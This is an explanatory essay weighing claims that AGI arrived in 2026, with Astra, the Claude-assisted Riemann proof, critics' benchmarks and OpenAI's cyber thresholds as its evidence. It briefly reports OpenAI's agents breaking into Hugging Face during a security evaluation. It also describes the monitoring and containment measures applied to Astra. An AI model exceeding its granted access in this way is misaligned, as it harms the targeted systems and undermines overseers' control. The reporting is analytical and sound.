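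The computer scientists Agüera y Arcas, then a vice president at Google Research, and Norvig made an earlier version of the case in Noema in 2023, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They admitted that ChatGPT and its rivals invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong, but thought that removing every flaw, including the ones humans share, would take superintelligence. They compared these models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it was already general-purpose, unlike its predecessors, because its operators could program it with loops and conditional instructions.

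The comparison helps separate breadth from quality, but an engineer could establish that ENIAC was general-purpose from the kinds of instruction it accepted, and there is no such proof for a language model. Researchers instead have to test the model on one task after another and decide how well it must do on each. Chen and colleagues required depth as well as the breadth that the 2023 article asked for, so they needed evidence of expert performance.

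Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, compared the earlier article to older predictions that had failed. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. This history is a good reason to be wary of announcements, but it doesn't show which step of the article's argument is wrong.

### Objections from philosophers

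Several philosophers challenged particular steps of the 2026 argument in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour alone is not enough to establish intelligence. He imagined a vast look-up table that lists a suitable reply to everything anyone could type. The table would pass any typed test, but only the people who wrote it would be intelligent. When we credit other people with intelligence, Maudlin argued, we also rely on knowing that they have human brains and aren't secretly consulting a phone. Similarly, he said, a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but a shopper who knows that convincing fakes are on sale should look harder.

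The look-up table shows that good answers do not guarantee intelligence. Chen and colleagues make the weaker claim that evidence accumulates and no single test is decisive. Nobody could build the table, which might have to be larger than the visible universe, so a real chatbot cannot work that way. Maudlin replied that the size was irrelevant, and that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being so large. He assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. The underlying disagreement is over whether "intelligence" refers to what a system can do or to how it does it.

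Another commenter, Will Conner, suggested that general intelligence requires the ability to form new goals in new situations and pursue them. Chen and colleagues had already argued that the Oracle of Delphi, if it answered every question accurately, would be intelligent even if it never did anything until someone consulted it. That is plausible as a claim about intelligence, but the oracle would not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* article, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because a model could have general intelligence in their sense without being AGI in OpenAI's.

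The authors' treatment of the body raises a similar problem. They call it an anthropocentric bias to require a body for intelligence, and point out that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Daniel Story noted that their own starting definition refers to the cognitive tasks humans can do, some of which involve movement and physical surroundings. Limiting the definition to tasks a person can do through text or a screen would make the argument more consistent, but its conclusion would then cover less of what humans do.

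The comparison with human error is the most persuasive part of the argument. Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination, but humans also have false memories and defend them with confidence. This shows only that making errors cannot disqualify a machine from counting as AGI. How often a system errs, and in what way, could still matter. One commenter observed that a philosophy professor can usually say where an answer might be weak, whereas a language model's errors are hard to predict.

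Chen and colleagues also dismiss the objection that models need far more data than children do. They argue that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one year. But by Chollet's definition, the player who needed less experience would be more intelligent, other things being equal. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on whether intelligence is measured by what a system can do now or by how it learns.

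### Forrester's "barely competent" AGI

Forrester, which sells research and advice to companies, defined AGI in August 2025 as software that pursues goals on its own in many domains. To do this, the software must teach itself new skills, work with people and other machines, and make its own tools. Forrester expected AGI to arrive in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. The competent stage would begin between 2026 and 2030.

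A system at this stage works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. It carries out related tasks over several days and detects gaps in its knowledge but can't reliably fill them. It improves its actions by criticising its own work and using its memory of the task. After Astra's release, Forrester compared the model with these criteria and announced that AGI was here, but "just barely competent".

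| Ability | What Forrester counts as meeting it | Limits that Forrester concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Building tools | Astra wrote its own Python libraries while playing unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games | None stated |
| Learning new skills | Astra noticed gaps and refined its approach during a run | The learning ends with the run, and it needed a harness that improved the model's memory |
| Collaborating | Current models can clarify a goal by exchanging messages with a user | They do so unreliably, and do not adapt to a user's preferences over months |

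By Forrester's own account, Astra barely passes the thresholds for two of the three abilities, and collaboration is its weakest. The verdict's one real strength is that Forrester wrote the criteria a year before applying them, so it could not have designed them to suit Astra.

But the first stage requires much less than Forrester's general definition, under which software must act autonomously and across domains. A system can be "competent" while working in one domain under close supervision. An agent that books flights well while an employee watches every step might qualify, so the employer couldn't tell from the AGI label whether the employee could stop watching.

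The evidence is also thin. Most of it comes from a set of games, and Forrester's post gives no result for related tasks that last several days, although handling such tasks is one of its criteria. Forrester also judged by its own standard, in a post that promotes its report and invites readers to book a session with its analysts. The verdict could still be right, but it is an analyst's judgement rather than the result of an independent test.

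### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest recent evidence of AI's peak ability comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he developed with Claude, the company's model. If Claude deserves enough of the credit, the result belongs in the top tier that Chen and colleagues described in February.

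The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. As Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, a formula proved in 1896 estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the true count is sometimes above this estimate and sometimes below it. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of this error to the zeta function, which takes in one number and returns another. The inputs that make the function return zero are called its zeros. Riemann thought that all of them, apart from a simple set of exceptions, lie on a single line. If he was right, the true count stays as close to the estimate as possible. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so checking examples could never prove the hypothesis.

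Alpöge's part in the work was substantial. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov's method relied on calculus in a way that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced this step with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how long the series had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that it "far outpaced me" near the end. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that he relied on a machine-written summary to describe them.

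This account is the main evidence about who did what. Alpöge has not published his prompts or said how much computing he used. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* states that Claude was clearly not working autonomously. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he published the proof the day after the company's stock market debut. He wrote that he would have finished earlier if he could have.

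The proof's correctness is more certain than how the credit for it should be divided. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to verify. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the basic axioms. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

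Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but not that the statement is really the Riemann hypothesis, so reviewers had to check both. Two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several separate checkers then verified the proof. The day after its release, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.

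VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a shorter version of about 76,000 lines has since also passed independent checks. An error in the proof is now very unlikely. But by early December no journal had published a complete human-readable account, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understood the argument. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. The institute's president said the rules dated from before AI.

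### From one proof to general ability

The proof came from an internal version of Claude, so it is limited evidence about other models. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that one of OpenAI's models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full result, in October. OpenAI had also used an unreleased model for its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Astra, the model Huang was praising, had different achievements. VentureBeat reports that it led the detailed proof work on a problem in particle physics, using a strategy from the physicist Nathaniel Craig. It also helped another physicist write a theory of quantum gravity, which remains unverified and contested.

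Together these results show that AI research is advancing very quickly, but not that any single system can do everything on the list. Inferring the second from the first is the mistake that the AGI Society warned against, and defenders can avoid it by looking at one model at a time. The argument from human imperfection still works if at least one model has the breadth and depth it requires. It doesn't need the Riemann proof, since Chen and colleagues had said that general intelligence doesn't require discoveries of that kind.

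A harder problem is that a model's outstanding work in mathematics is little guide to how badly it might do at ordinary tasks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

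Lean can check a proof and reject it if it is faulty, which gives mathematics an unusual advantage: a failed attempt does no damage, and the model can try again. Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing he used, so outsiders don't know how many attempts failed before the proof was complete. An agent planning a wedding has no comparable program to check its work, so if it books the hall for the wrong Saturday, the couple may not find out until they have sent the invitations.

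Claude may have struggled with a more ordinary task during the same project. Alpöge said that when he asked it to put the proof into words, it produced an enormous, unreadable draft. This is weak evidence, because several outlets reported the draft's length as 250,000 pages and Alpöge later apologised for a joke about that figure. But it fits the pattern that Brockman called "jagged".

Defenders can reply that people are uneven too. A brilliant mathematician may be hopeless at planning a wedding, and nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. That is a fair point, but we have good reason to expect a certain minimum from people. A woman who can prove a hard theorem can almost certainly remember what she agreed yesterday and notice that she has booked two events for the same hour. It is less safe to assume this of a language model. Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told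 Johnson that models learned about the world in ways unlike human learning, and that researchers lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged.

Another defence is that models fail at some tasks because of their harness, the software and equipment around them. *AGI is Here*, a forum post about two models that preceded Astra, considers whether they are flexible enough to attempt most tasks a human can. They can't make a peanut butter sandwich, for example. The post attributes this mainly to the harness, and predicts that they could do it after a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics. A poor harness can hide what a model is able to do, but this prediction is about a system that nobody has built yet, so it can't show that AGI has already arrived.

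### The charge that critics keep raising the bar

Defenders often say that critics change the definition of AGI whenever a machine comes close to meeting it. Forrester calls this the biggest mistake independent commentators make, and accuses them of moving the standard towards superintelligence. Its example is Marcus, who helped develop one definition of AGI. In Forrester's view, he then shifted the debate to ten requirements taken from a bet, several of which would demand more than human ability.

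Chen and colleagues also think that industry's standards distort the question of whether a machine is intelligent. Companies want systems that are perfectly reliable, learn instantly or make revolutionary discoveries, because such systems would be profitable, but no individual person meets these standards.

The charge is fair against anyone who accepts a test and then rejects it once a machine passes, or who demands that a machine never make a mistake. Many of the other demands are more modest. An ordinary office worker remembers a client's preferences from one month to the next, and Forrester itself says that current models don't adapt in this way. Asking an AI agent to retain what it learns, or to make no more booking errors than a competent travel agent, holds it to a human standard.

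Critics who think Astra falls short of the Charter definition haven't changed the standard for AGI, because OpenAI chose that definition in 2018, before any of these models existed.

Defenders have also lowered the standard for AGI. Forrester's first stage drops the autonomy and breadth that its general definition requires. *AGI is Here* concedes that current models are not AGI "the way we expected it", since people often use the word for a system that has completely solved continual learning.

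## The case that AGI has not arrived

People can be optimistic about AI and still think AGI has not arrived. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within a few years but thinks today's models still lack abilities it would need. In May 2026 he described the coming year of AI agents as "a little bit like a practice run", according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. Others point to tests that no model has passed, or argue that a language model is the wrong kind of system to become AGI.

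### Missing abilities

In an April 2026 interview with Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, Hassabis named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved problems. He also wanted AI to be more consistent. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* explains that assistants can lose track of important information during a long task, and that models that can solve difficult mathematics problems still make basic logical mistakes.

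Continual learning is the ability to keep learning after release. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Training adjusts these numbers, and the company normally stops adjusting them when it releases the model. After that, the model can use newer information only if it is in the context window, the text the model can take in at one time. When the task ends, that information is lost unless the harness has saved it.

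A system with continual learning would keep changing after its release. Suppose an airline moves its insurance offer to the last page of the checkout, and an AI booking agent buys the insurance by mistake. A human travel agent who made this mistake would probably become more careful on other airlines' websites too. A model with fixed weights would be just as likely to make it again. Its harness could save a note about the last page and show it to the model before every booking. An accurate note would prevent the same error if the model followed it, but it might not help with a different trick on another website.

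Brockman thinks it may be enough for models to take notes. He told Stratechery that two years earlier, people would have said AI needed very long context windows. Developers instead gave models shorter windows and a scratchpad, and he said this approach had gone "unreasonably far".

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 give him some support. The model scored far higher on OpenAI's harness, which improved its memory, than on the standard one, with the same weights. Better memory outside the model can therefore greatly improve performance within a task. But Forrester noted that Astra lost what it had learned when the run ended, so the result doesn't show that an agent would get better at a job over several months.

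Brockman is right that the mechanism shouldn't matter, just as it doesn't matter whether a colleague remembers a client's preferences or looks them up in a notebook. To answer the objection, an agent has to do better in its sixth month than in its first, including in situations its notes don't cover, whether it improves by using a scratchpad or by changing its weights.

It would presumably meet Hassabis's requirements too, if it also kept track of long tasks and stopped making elementary mistakes. He listed them about five months before OpenAI released Astra, so he didn't design them to exclude it. But he didn't say how well a system must do to meet them, and two people could watch the same agent for six months and disagree about whether it had improved enough. As the head of a rival laboratory, he also has a commercial reason not to concede that OpenAI reached AGI first.

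### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus has been specific about what would count as evidence. On 30 December 2024, he and Brundage published a bet on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Most of the tasks come from tests that Marcus proposed in 2023 and 2024. If AI can perform at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

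A panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide their bet. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to a task at modest cost (the suggested figures are $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work). Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the outcome to depend on advances in hardware.

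They say ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, two require expert ability, and four would test the limits of the most skilled humans. The table assigns the tasks to these levels in the order the bet lists them.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it; write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
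| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries; convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten, according to *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread that reproduces his remarks. He may have revised this soon afterwards. Daily News' *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that Marcus credited Astra with one or two, but this is weak evidence because the short summary doesn't quote him or say which ones.

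Astra probably comes closest on video games. It had not seen the ARC-AGI-3 games before, yet Live Science reports that it played more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed about half as many actions as human solvers. But these games are small puzzles with fixed rules, and the bet requires the basics of "almost any new video game". A judge could reasonably ask to see Astra learn a racing game and a strategy game first.

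Recent work in mathematics bears on two other tasks in the bet. One is to convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Astra came close to this when it helped to convert another model's Navier–Stokes proof, but under a later clarification, a system must convert proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics and succeed with all of them. The other task is to make a Nobel-quality discovery with little or no human involvement. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be as important as such a discovery, but Levent Alpöge contributed substantially to it.

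The evidence on invented facts is hard to interpret. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 51%, down from 92%. The tests must have been very different, and neither shows whether Astra can write an obituary or a legal brief without making anything up. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than Sol at reasoning over long documents, which is a bad sign for the novel task.

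On this evidence, no system has demonstrably completed any of the ten tasks in full, though a panel might soon accept that one has completed the video game task. The standard is fair to Astra in one respect, because Marcus and Brundage published it 20 months before the model came out.

The threshold of eight partly supports Forrester's complaint that the list demands more than human ability. A system that completed every task in the first two rows of the table would have only six successes, so it would need two more from the last row. Most people will never write a prize-winning book or make a major scientific discovery. But Marcus and Brundage wrote only that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, not that AGI requires eight, so a system that managed six could still be AGI.

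This list comes from the 2024 bet and the other definition came out in 2025, so Forrester is wrong to say that Marcus shifted to the list from an earlier definition. It is fair to say, though, that Marcus has held Astra to the more demanding of the two.

Marcus's answer to Huang in September was mainly about who gets to decide whether AGI has arrived. Forrester quotes him calling Huang's claim an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Huang's post did not define AGI. Lex Fridman, the podcast host, proposed even the billion-dollar test that Huang accepted in March, and Fortune (2026) reports that few AI researchers agree with it. Marcus's complaint explains why Huang's claim was harder to check than the bet, which has a list anyone can compare a model with, but it doesn't show that Huang was wrong.

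### The wrong kind of system

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, objects to how companies are trying to reach AGI. He argues that making language models larger will not by itself produce human-level intelligence and that AI needs world models, according to oracore.dev's *Why Jensen Huang Is Wrong About AGI Being Achieved*.

A world model is an internal representation of how things behave, which a system can use to predict the effects of an action before taking it. Someone carrying a full cup of coffee slows down at a doorway because she can imagine the spill. A language model learns mostly by predicting text, and it may have processed thousands of descriptions of spilled coffee. People disagree about whether this teaches it enough about objects and causes to plan well in situations nobody has described.

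In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society in London, Gary Marcus called large language models "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit people's tendency to credit programs with human abilities. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he also said scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power, are only observed trends and that the trend had begun to fade. He doesn't think AGI is impossible, and in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he described language models as useful preparation for it.

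Two results from the autumn of 2026 count against the view that these systems only imitate. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, roughly six months after the leading models had scored about 1%. To do well, a player has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and predict what its moves will do, which requires something like a small world model. The Riemann proof is also hard to explain as imitation, because there was no earlier proof to copy.

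Neither result settles the matter, because both come from closed systems of rules. A model that can predict a puzzle game might still be poor at predicting what a toddler will do near a hot stove. OpenAI has also not disclosed how Astra works, and Brockman declined to discuss its architecture with Stratechery. Astra's success would support LeCun's argument if the company added something that works like a world model, but would be evidence against it if Astra is just a larger language model with more training.

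The evidence on scaling is also mixed, since greater computing power seems to have produced large gains in some areas and none in others. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, yet Live Science reports that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, the same as Sol, and cost about 75% more per task. That result fits Marcus's claim that scaling is fading, but the jump on ARC-AGI-3 does not.

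LeCun's argument, as oracore.dev summarises it, doesn't include a test that a language model could pass. The kitchen task that Marcus and Brundage left out of their bet would be a reasonable one. If a robot controlled by a language model could cook meals in several kitchens it had never seen, it would be hard to maintain that such models can't learn how the physical world works. Marcus proposed the task well before Astra, so he couldn't have chosen it to exclude that model. LeCun might not accept the test, however, since he could attribute the robot's success to whatever the engineers had added to control it.

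Even if LeCun is right about the method, that doesn't directly show that Astra isn't AGI. Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, and under OpenAI's Charter any autonomous system that outperformed people at most paid work would qualify, however it was built. LeCun's argument gives a reason to expect language models to fail at some important tasks, but critics still have to find those failures to show that Astra falls short.

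### Experts who answered Brockman

Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, expects such failures to be easy to find. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he would eat his hat if it did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. The ARC-AGI-3 score hadn't persuaded him because the benchmark measures fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and how efficiently a system adapts, which are only part of human intelligence. He doubts that any single test could cover the rest.

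Walsh's point about the benchmark is sound, and the ARC Prize Foundation also declined to call Astra AGI. His prediction about eight-year-olds is harder to assess because he didn't name a task. He was talking about cognitive abilities, so physical skills such as tying a shoelace don't count. He would presumably change his mind if people searched thoroughly for simple mental tasks that Astra can't do and found none. He proposed this standard after Astra's release and didn't specify how long the search should last.

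Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she doesn't believe, on the public evidence, that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. She argued that a high benchmark score shows that a system does well on that benchmark, but cannot by itself show that the system has become a fundamentally different kind of intelligence.

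Johnson's argument is effective against Brockman, who, The Next Web reports, used the definition "generally smarter than humans". She objected that this doesn't specify which humans the system must be smarter than, or at what. But her argument works equally well against anyone who confidently says that AGI is not here, since that judgement also needs a measurable standard. It therefore supports calling the claim that AGI has arrived unproven, but not calling it false. To satisfy her, researchers would first have to agree on a definition and a way to measure it. She named no existing standard that Astra had failed.

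Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers in AI at Stanford University, questioned whether OpenAI's published scores were reliable. According to Live Science, a draft sent to news organisations before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the public page gave 99.9%. After the launch, OpenAI changed the published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Reuel and Hardy blamed "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with small changes to the prompts, the harness or the computing power until the score is as high as possible.

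Such a score shows what a model can do under the best conditions, but a customer using ordinary settings might get much worse results. The criticism weakens OpenAI's own figures more than the independent ones. The ARC Prize Foundation ran the ARC-AGI-3 tests itself, and Astra greatly outscored earlier models even on the harness OpenAI did not design.

OpenAI would meet Reuel and Hardy's concern if it published its test settings in advance and outsiders got similar scores with them. Researchers had asked for better testing practices before Astra existed. *Benchmarking is Broken*, a 2025 paper by Zerui Cheng, Stella Wohnig and others, warned that repeated tuning makes scores less trustworthy, especially when developers leave basic methods out of their documentation.

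Live Science also cites a result that is more relevant to the Charter's definition of AGI. On GDPval-AA v2, which tests models on realistic work from 44 occupations, Astra ranked well below where Sol had been. A model can drop in a ranking because its competitors have improved, so this doesn't prove that Astra is worse at office work than Sol. But if Astra had become better than people at most economically valuable work, one would expect a clear advance on a benchmark of workplace tasks.

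## The case that AGI is not a useful thing to declare

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study how to evaluate AI agents, think that little depends on whether AGI has arrived, although defenders and critics of the claim both treat the question as important. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that a company's declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event", whatever definition the company uses, because no level of ability would by itself have sudden effects on the world. Altman has also dismissed the significance of a declaration, because he sees progress as continuous.

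Kapoor and Narayanan were writing just after OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use other tools while it worked through a problem. The commentators Tyler Cowen and Ethan Mollick had already called it a kind of AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan didn't find this absurd. They imagined a much more competent system with the same design, which could find any web page it needed and download any code. It would be superhuman at chess because it could run a chess engine, and it might well meet some definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn lasting skills from experience without retraining, and they expected it to fail badly at many real tasks.

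### The argument and its premises

In their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Building the bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and the effects on world politics were immediate. They argue that AGI would be neither obvious nor immediately consequential. Their argument has five main premises, only some of which are empirical.

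| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| A milestone is worth acting on only if people can recognise it and it soon has large effects | A standard, which evidence cannot confirm or refute |
| No definition of AGI identifies a point that people could recognise at the time and expect to matter | Partly conceptual, partly empirical |
| AI changes the economy only as people adopt it, which takes decades | Empirical, based on earlier technologies |
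| The danger from AI depends on how much power people give it, and they can limit that power | A conceptual distinction and an empirical prediction |
| AGI would not necessarily lead to runaway self-improvement | Empirical |

They conclude that a declaration gives businesses, developers and policymakers no reason to change their plans.

Kapoor and Narayanan object that the Charter's definition describes the state of the world more than an AI system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows it to run large experiments on people, so no laboratory test of the model could settle the question. A definition based on the system's inner workings avoids this problem, but it is hard to observe whether a model understands causes as a person does. Benchmark scores are easier to observe, but developers can raise them without making the system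 more useful.

The economic premise is based on the history of earlier technologies. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and laws had to adapt. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3% a year, and it mattered because the growth lasted. Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to rivalry between countries. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They thought a country would gain more from using AI well than from reaching AGI a few months early.

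A few earlier technologies provide only limited evidence of how quickly AI will be adopted. Companies can deliver AI over the internet without rewiring a factory, which could make adoption faster, though it wouldn't remove the need to retrain staff or change the law.

A booking agent illustrates the difference between capability and power. If the agent can only suggest flights, its mistakes do the traveller little harm. The same model could spend her savings if it had her bank details and could pay without approval. Kapoor and Narayanan expect businesses to supervise such systems because mistakes are expensive, and want regulation to strengthen that incentive where necessary.

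But an AI system can also gain access that nobody meant to give it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The agents gained access through a particular skill, hacking, so the incident is a better reason to monitor that skill than to look for a general threshold called AGI.

The premise about self-improvement is the most disputed. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that this loop will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce models capable enough to make Kapoor and Narayanan's bottlenecks irrelevant. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that computing costs, the slow collection of real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas would still hold back AI research.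 They admit they could be wrong and that change might then be sudden. They also point out that a system could be AGI without being close to recursive self-improvement, or close to it without being AGI.

They later wrote a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology "before strong AGI", which leaves open the possibility that it will stop being normal afterwards. It is therefore harder to argue that no threshold could ever matter than that Brockman's and Huang's statements didn't mark one.

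The conclusion was also slightly too broad when Kapoor and Narayanan published it in May 2025, because Microsoft could then have lost some of its rights if AGI had been declared. But that effect came from Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, and the two companies removed it by signing a new one.

### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the term "AGI" does damage long before anyone declares AGI, because it gives researchers a poor goal. People use it to mean different things, so they seem to agree on an aim when they don't. Developers can then pursue their own version of the goal, and people outside the field may assume that a system has achieved something it hasn't. For example, a company that uses "AGI" to mean a high score on reasoning tests could mislead a customer who takes it to mean a dependable assistant.

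Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that vague goals make for weak experiments, because researchers can interpret almost any result as progress if nobody has specified which results would count against a claim. They use the term "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions. The developer of an agent that books flights can do this by choosing a range of airline websites and common problems. A system that is supposed to do anything, anywhere, has no standard conditions, so its developer may release it without having decided which failures matter.

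They recommend setting specific goals, pursuing many of them at once, and involving more disciplines and more of the people AI affects. If the field insists on a single overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting people, which is at least as vague as AGI. They answer that researchers already have established ways to find out whether a technology meets people's needs, which is true once someone has made the goal specific by choosing a particular product and group of users.

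The paper argues for a position and doesn't measure how much harm the goal of AGI has done. It cites the decades when researchers neglected deep learning while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which are programs built from rules supplied by specialists. That history shows the danger of a whole field backing one approach. However, OpenAI has pursued AGI since it was founded and has built some of the most capable models in the world, so a vague ambition can still lead to useful engineering.

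### What a shared threshold could do

Critics of the term also have to explain what would serve its practical purposes instead. A shared threshold could help governments coordinate, because each could prepare for the same event without negotiating again when it happened. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves accept that strong consensus on a goal can be crucial for collective action, as in the climate crisis, though they don't think AI research should start by assuming that it needs such consensus.

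A threshold can also trigger obligations that people agreed to in advance, such as OpenAI's promise to help a rival that is close to AGI. Companies may accept such a duty more easily before they know who will be ahead. A threshold also helps forecasters, because a prediction that a system will pass a published test by 2030 can turn out to be wrong, while a prediction that AI will be "transformative" by then is almost impossible to refute.

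Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss a 2023 proposal by Morris and others to divide AGI into levels, much as the car industry grades automated driving, and to link the standards to specific risks. They concede that better definitions like this might reduce the problems they describe, but object that the word has so much cultural significance that even a careful definition would encourage hype.

A shared threshold needs a written rule and a known consequence to be useful. The Charter's promise still has no such rule, which makes it less useful as a threshold.

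### Thresholds for specific abilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has thresholds for particular dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, a model reaches the "Critical" cybersecurity level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in several well-protected real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad objective.

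In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the assessment was preliminary and OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. The company nevertheless paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It introduced isolated testing environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of the model's weights. It also monitored Astra's written reasoning with systems that could interrupt dangerous activity. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before its release. The restrictions on Astra's release in September followed from the same threshold.

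Brockman's opinion that AGI was here concerned the same model at the same launch, but it is not known to have changed how OpenAI released Astra. The cybersecurity threshold was more useful because testers can check whether an exploit works, and because OpenAI acted on a serious possibility without waiting for certainty and took precautions suited to the danger. Someone told only that Astra might be AGI would not know whether to protect a computer network, retrain staff or do nothing.

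The cybersecurity threshold also has weaknesses. OpenAI wrote the rule, assessed the model and chose the response. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was revising the framework after Astra had come close to the threshold. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, which suggests that OpenAI was becoming stricter in practice. But OpenAI could also relax its rules when a model approaches the threshold, and the expense gives it a reason to. An outside panel, like the one OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on for AGI in 2025, would partly remedy this, and it would have a clearer question to answer than the AGI panel.

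Specific thresholds can also miss dangers that nobody thought to list, or that arise when a system combines several moderate abilities. This is probably the best remaining argument for a general threshold. But a general threshold would be useful only if it had its own test and required response.

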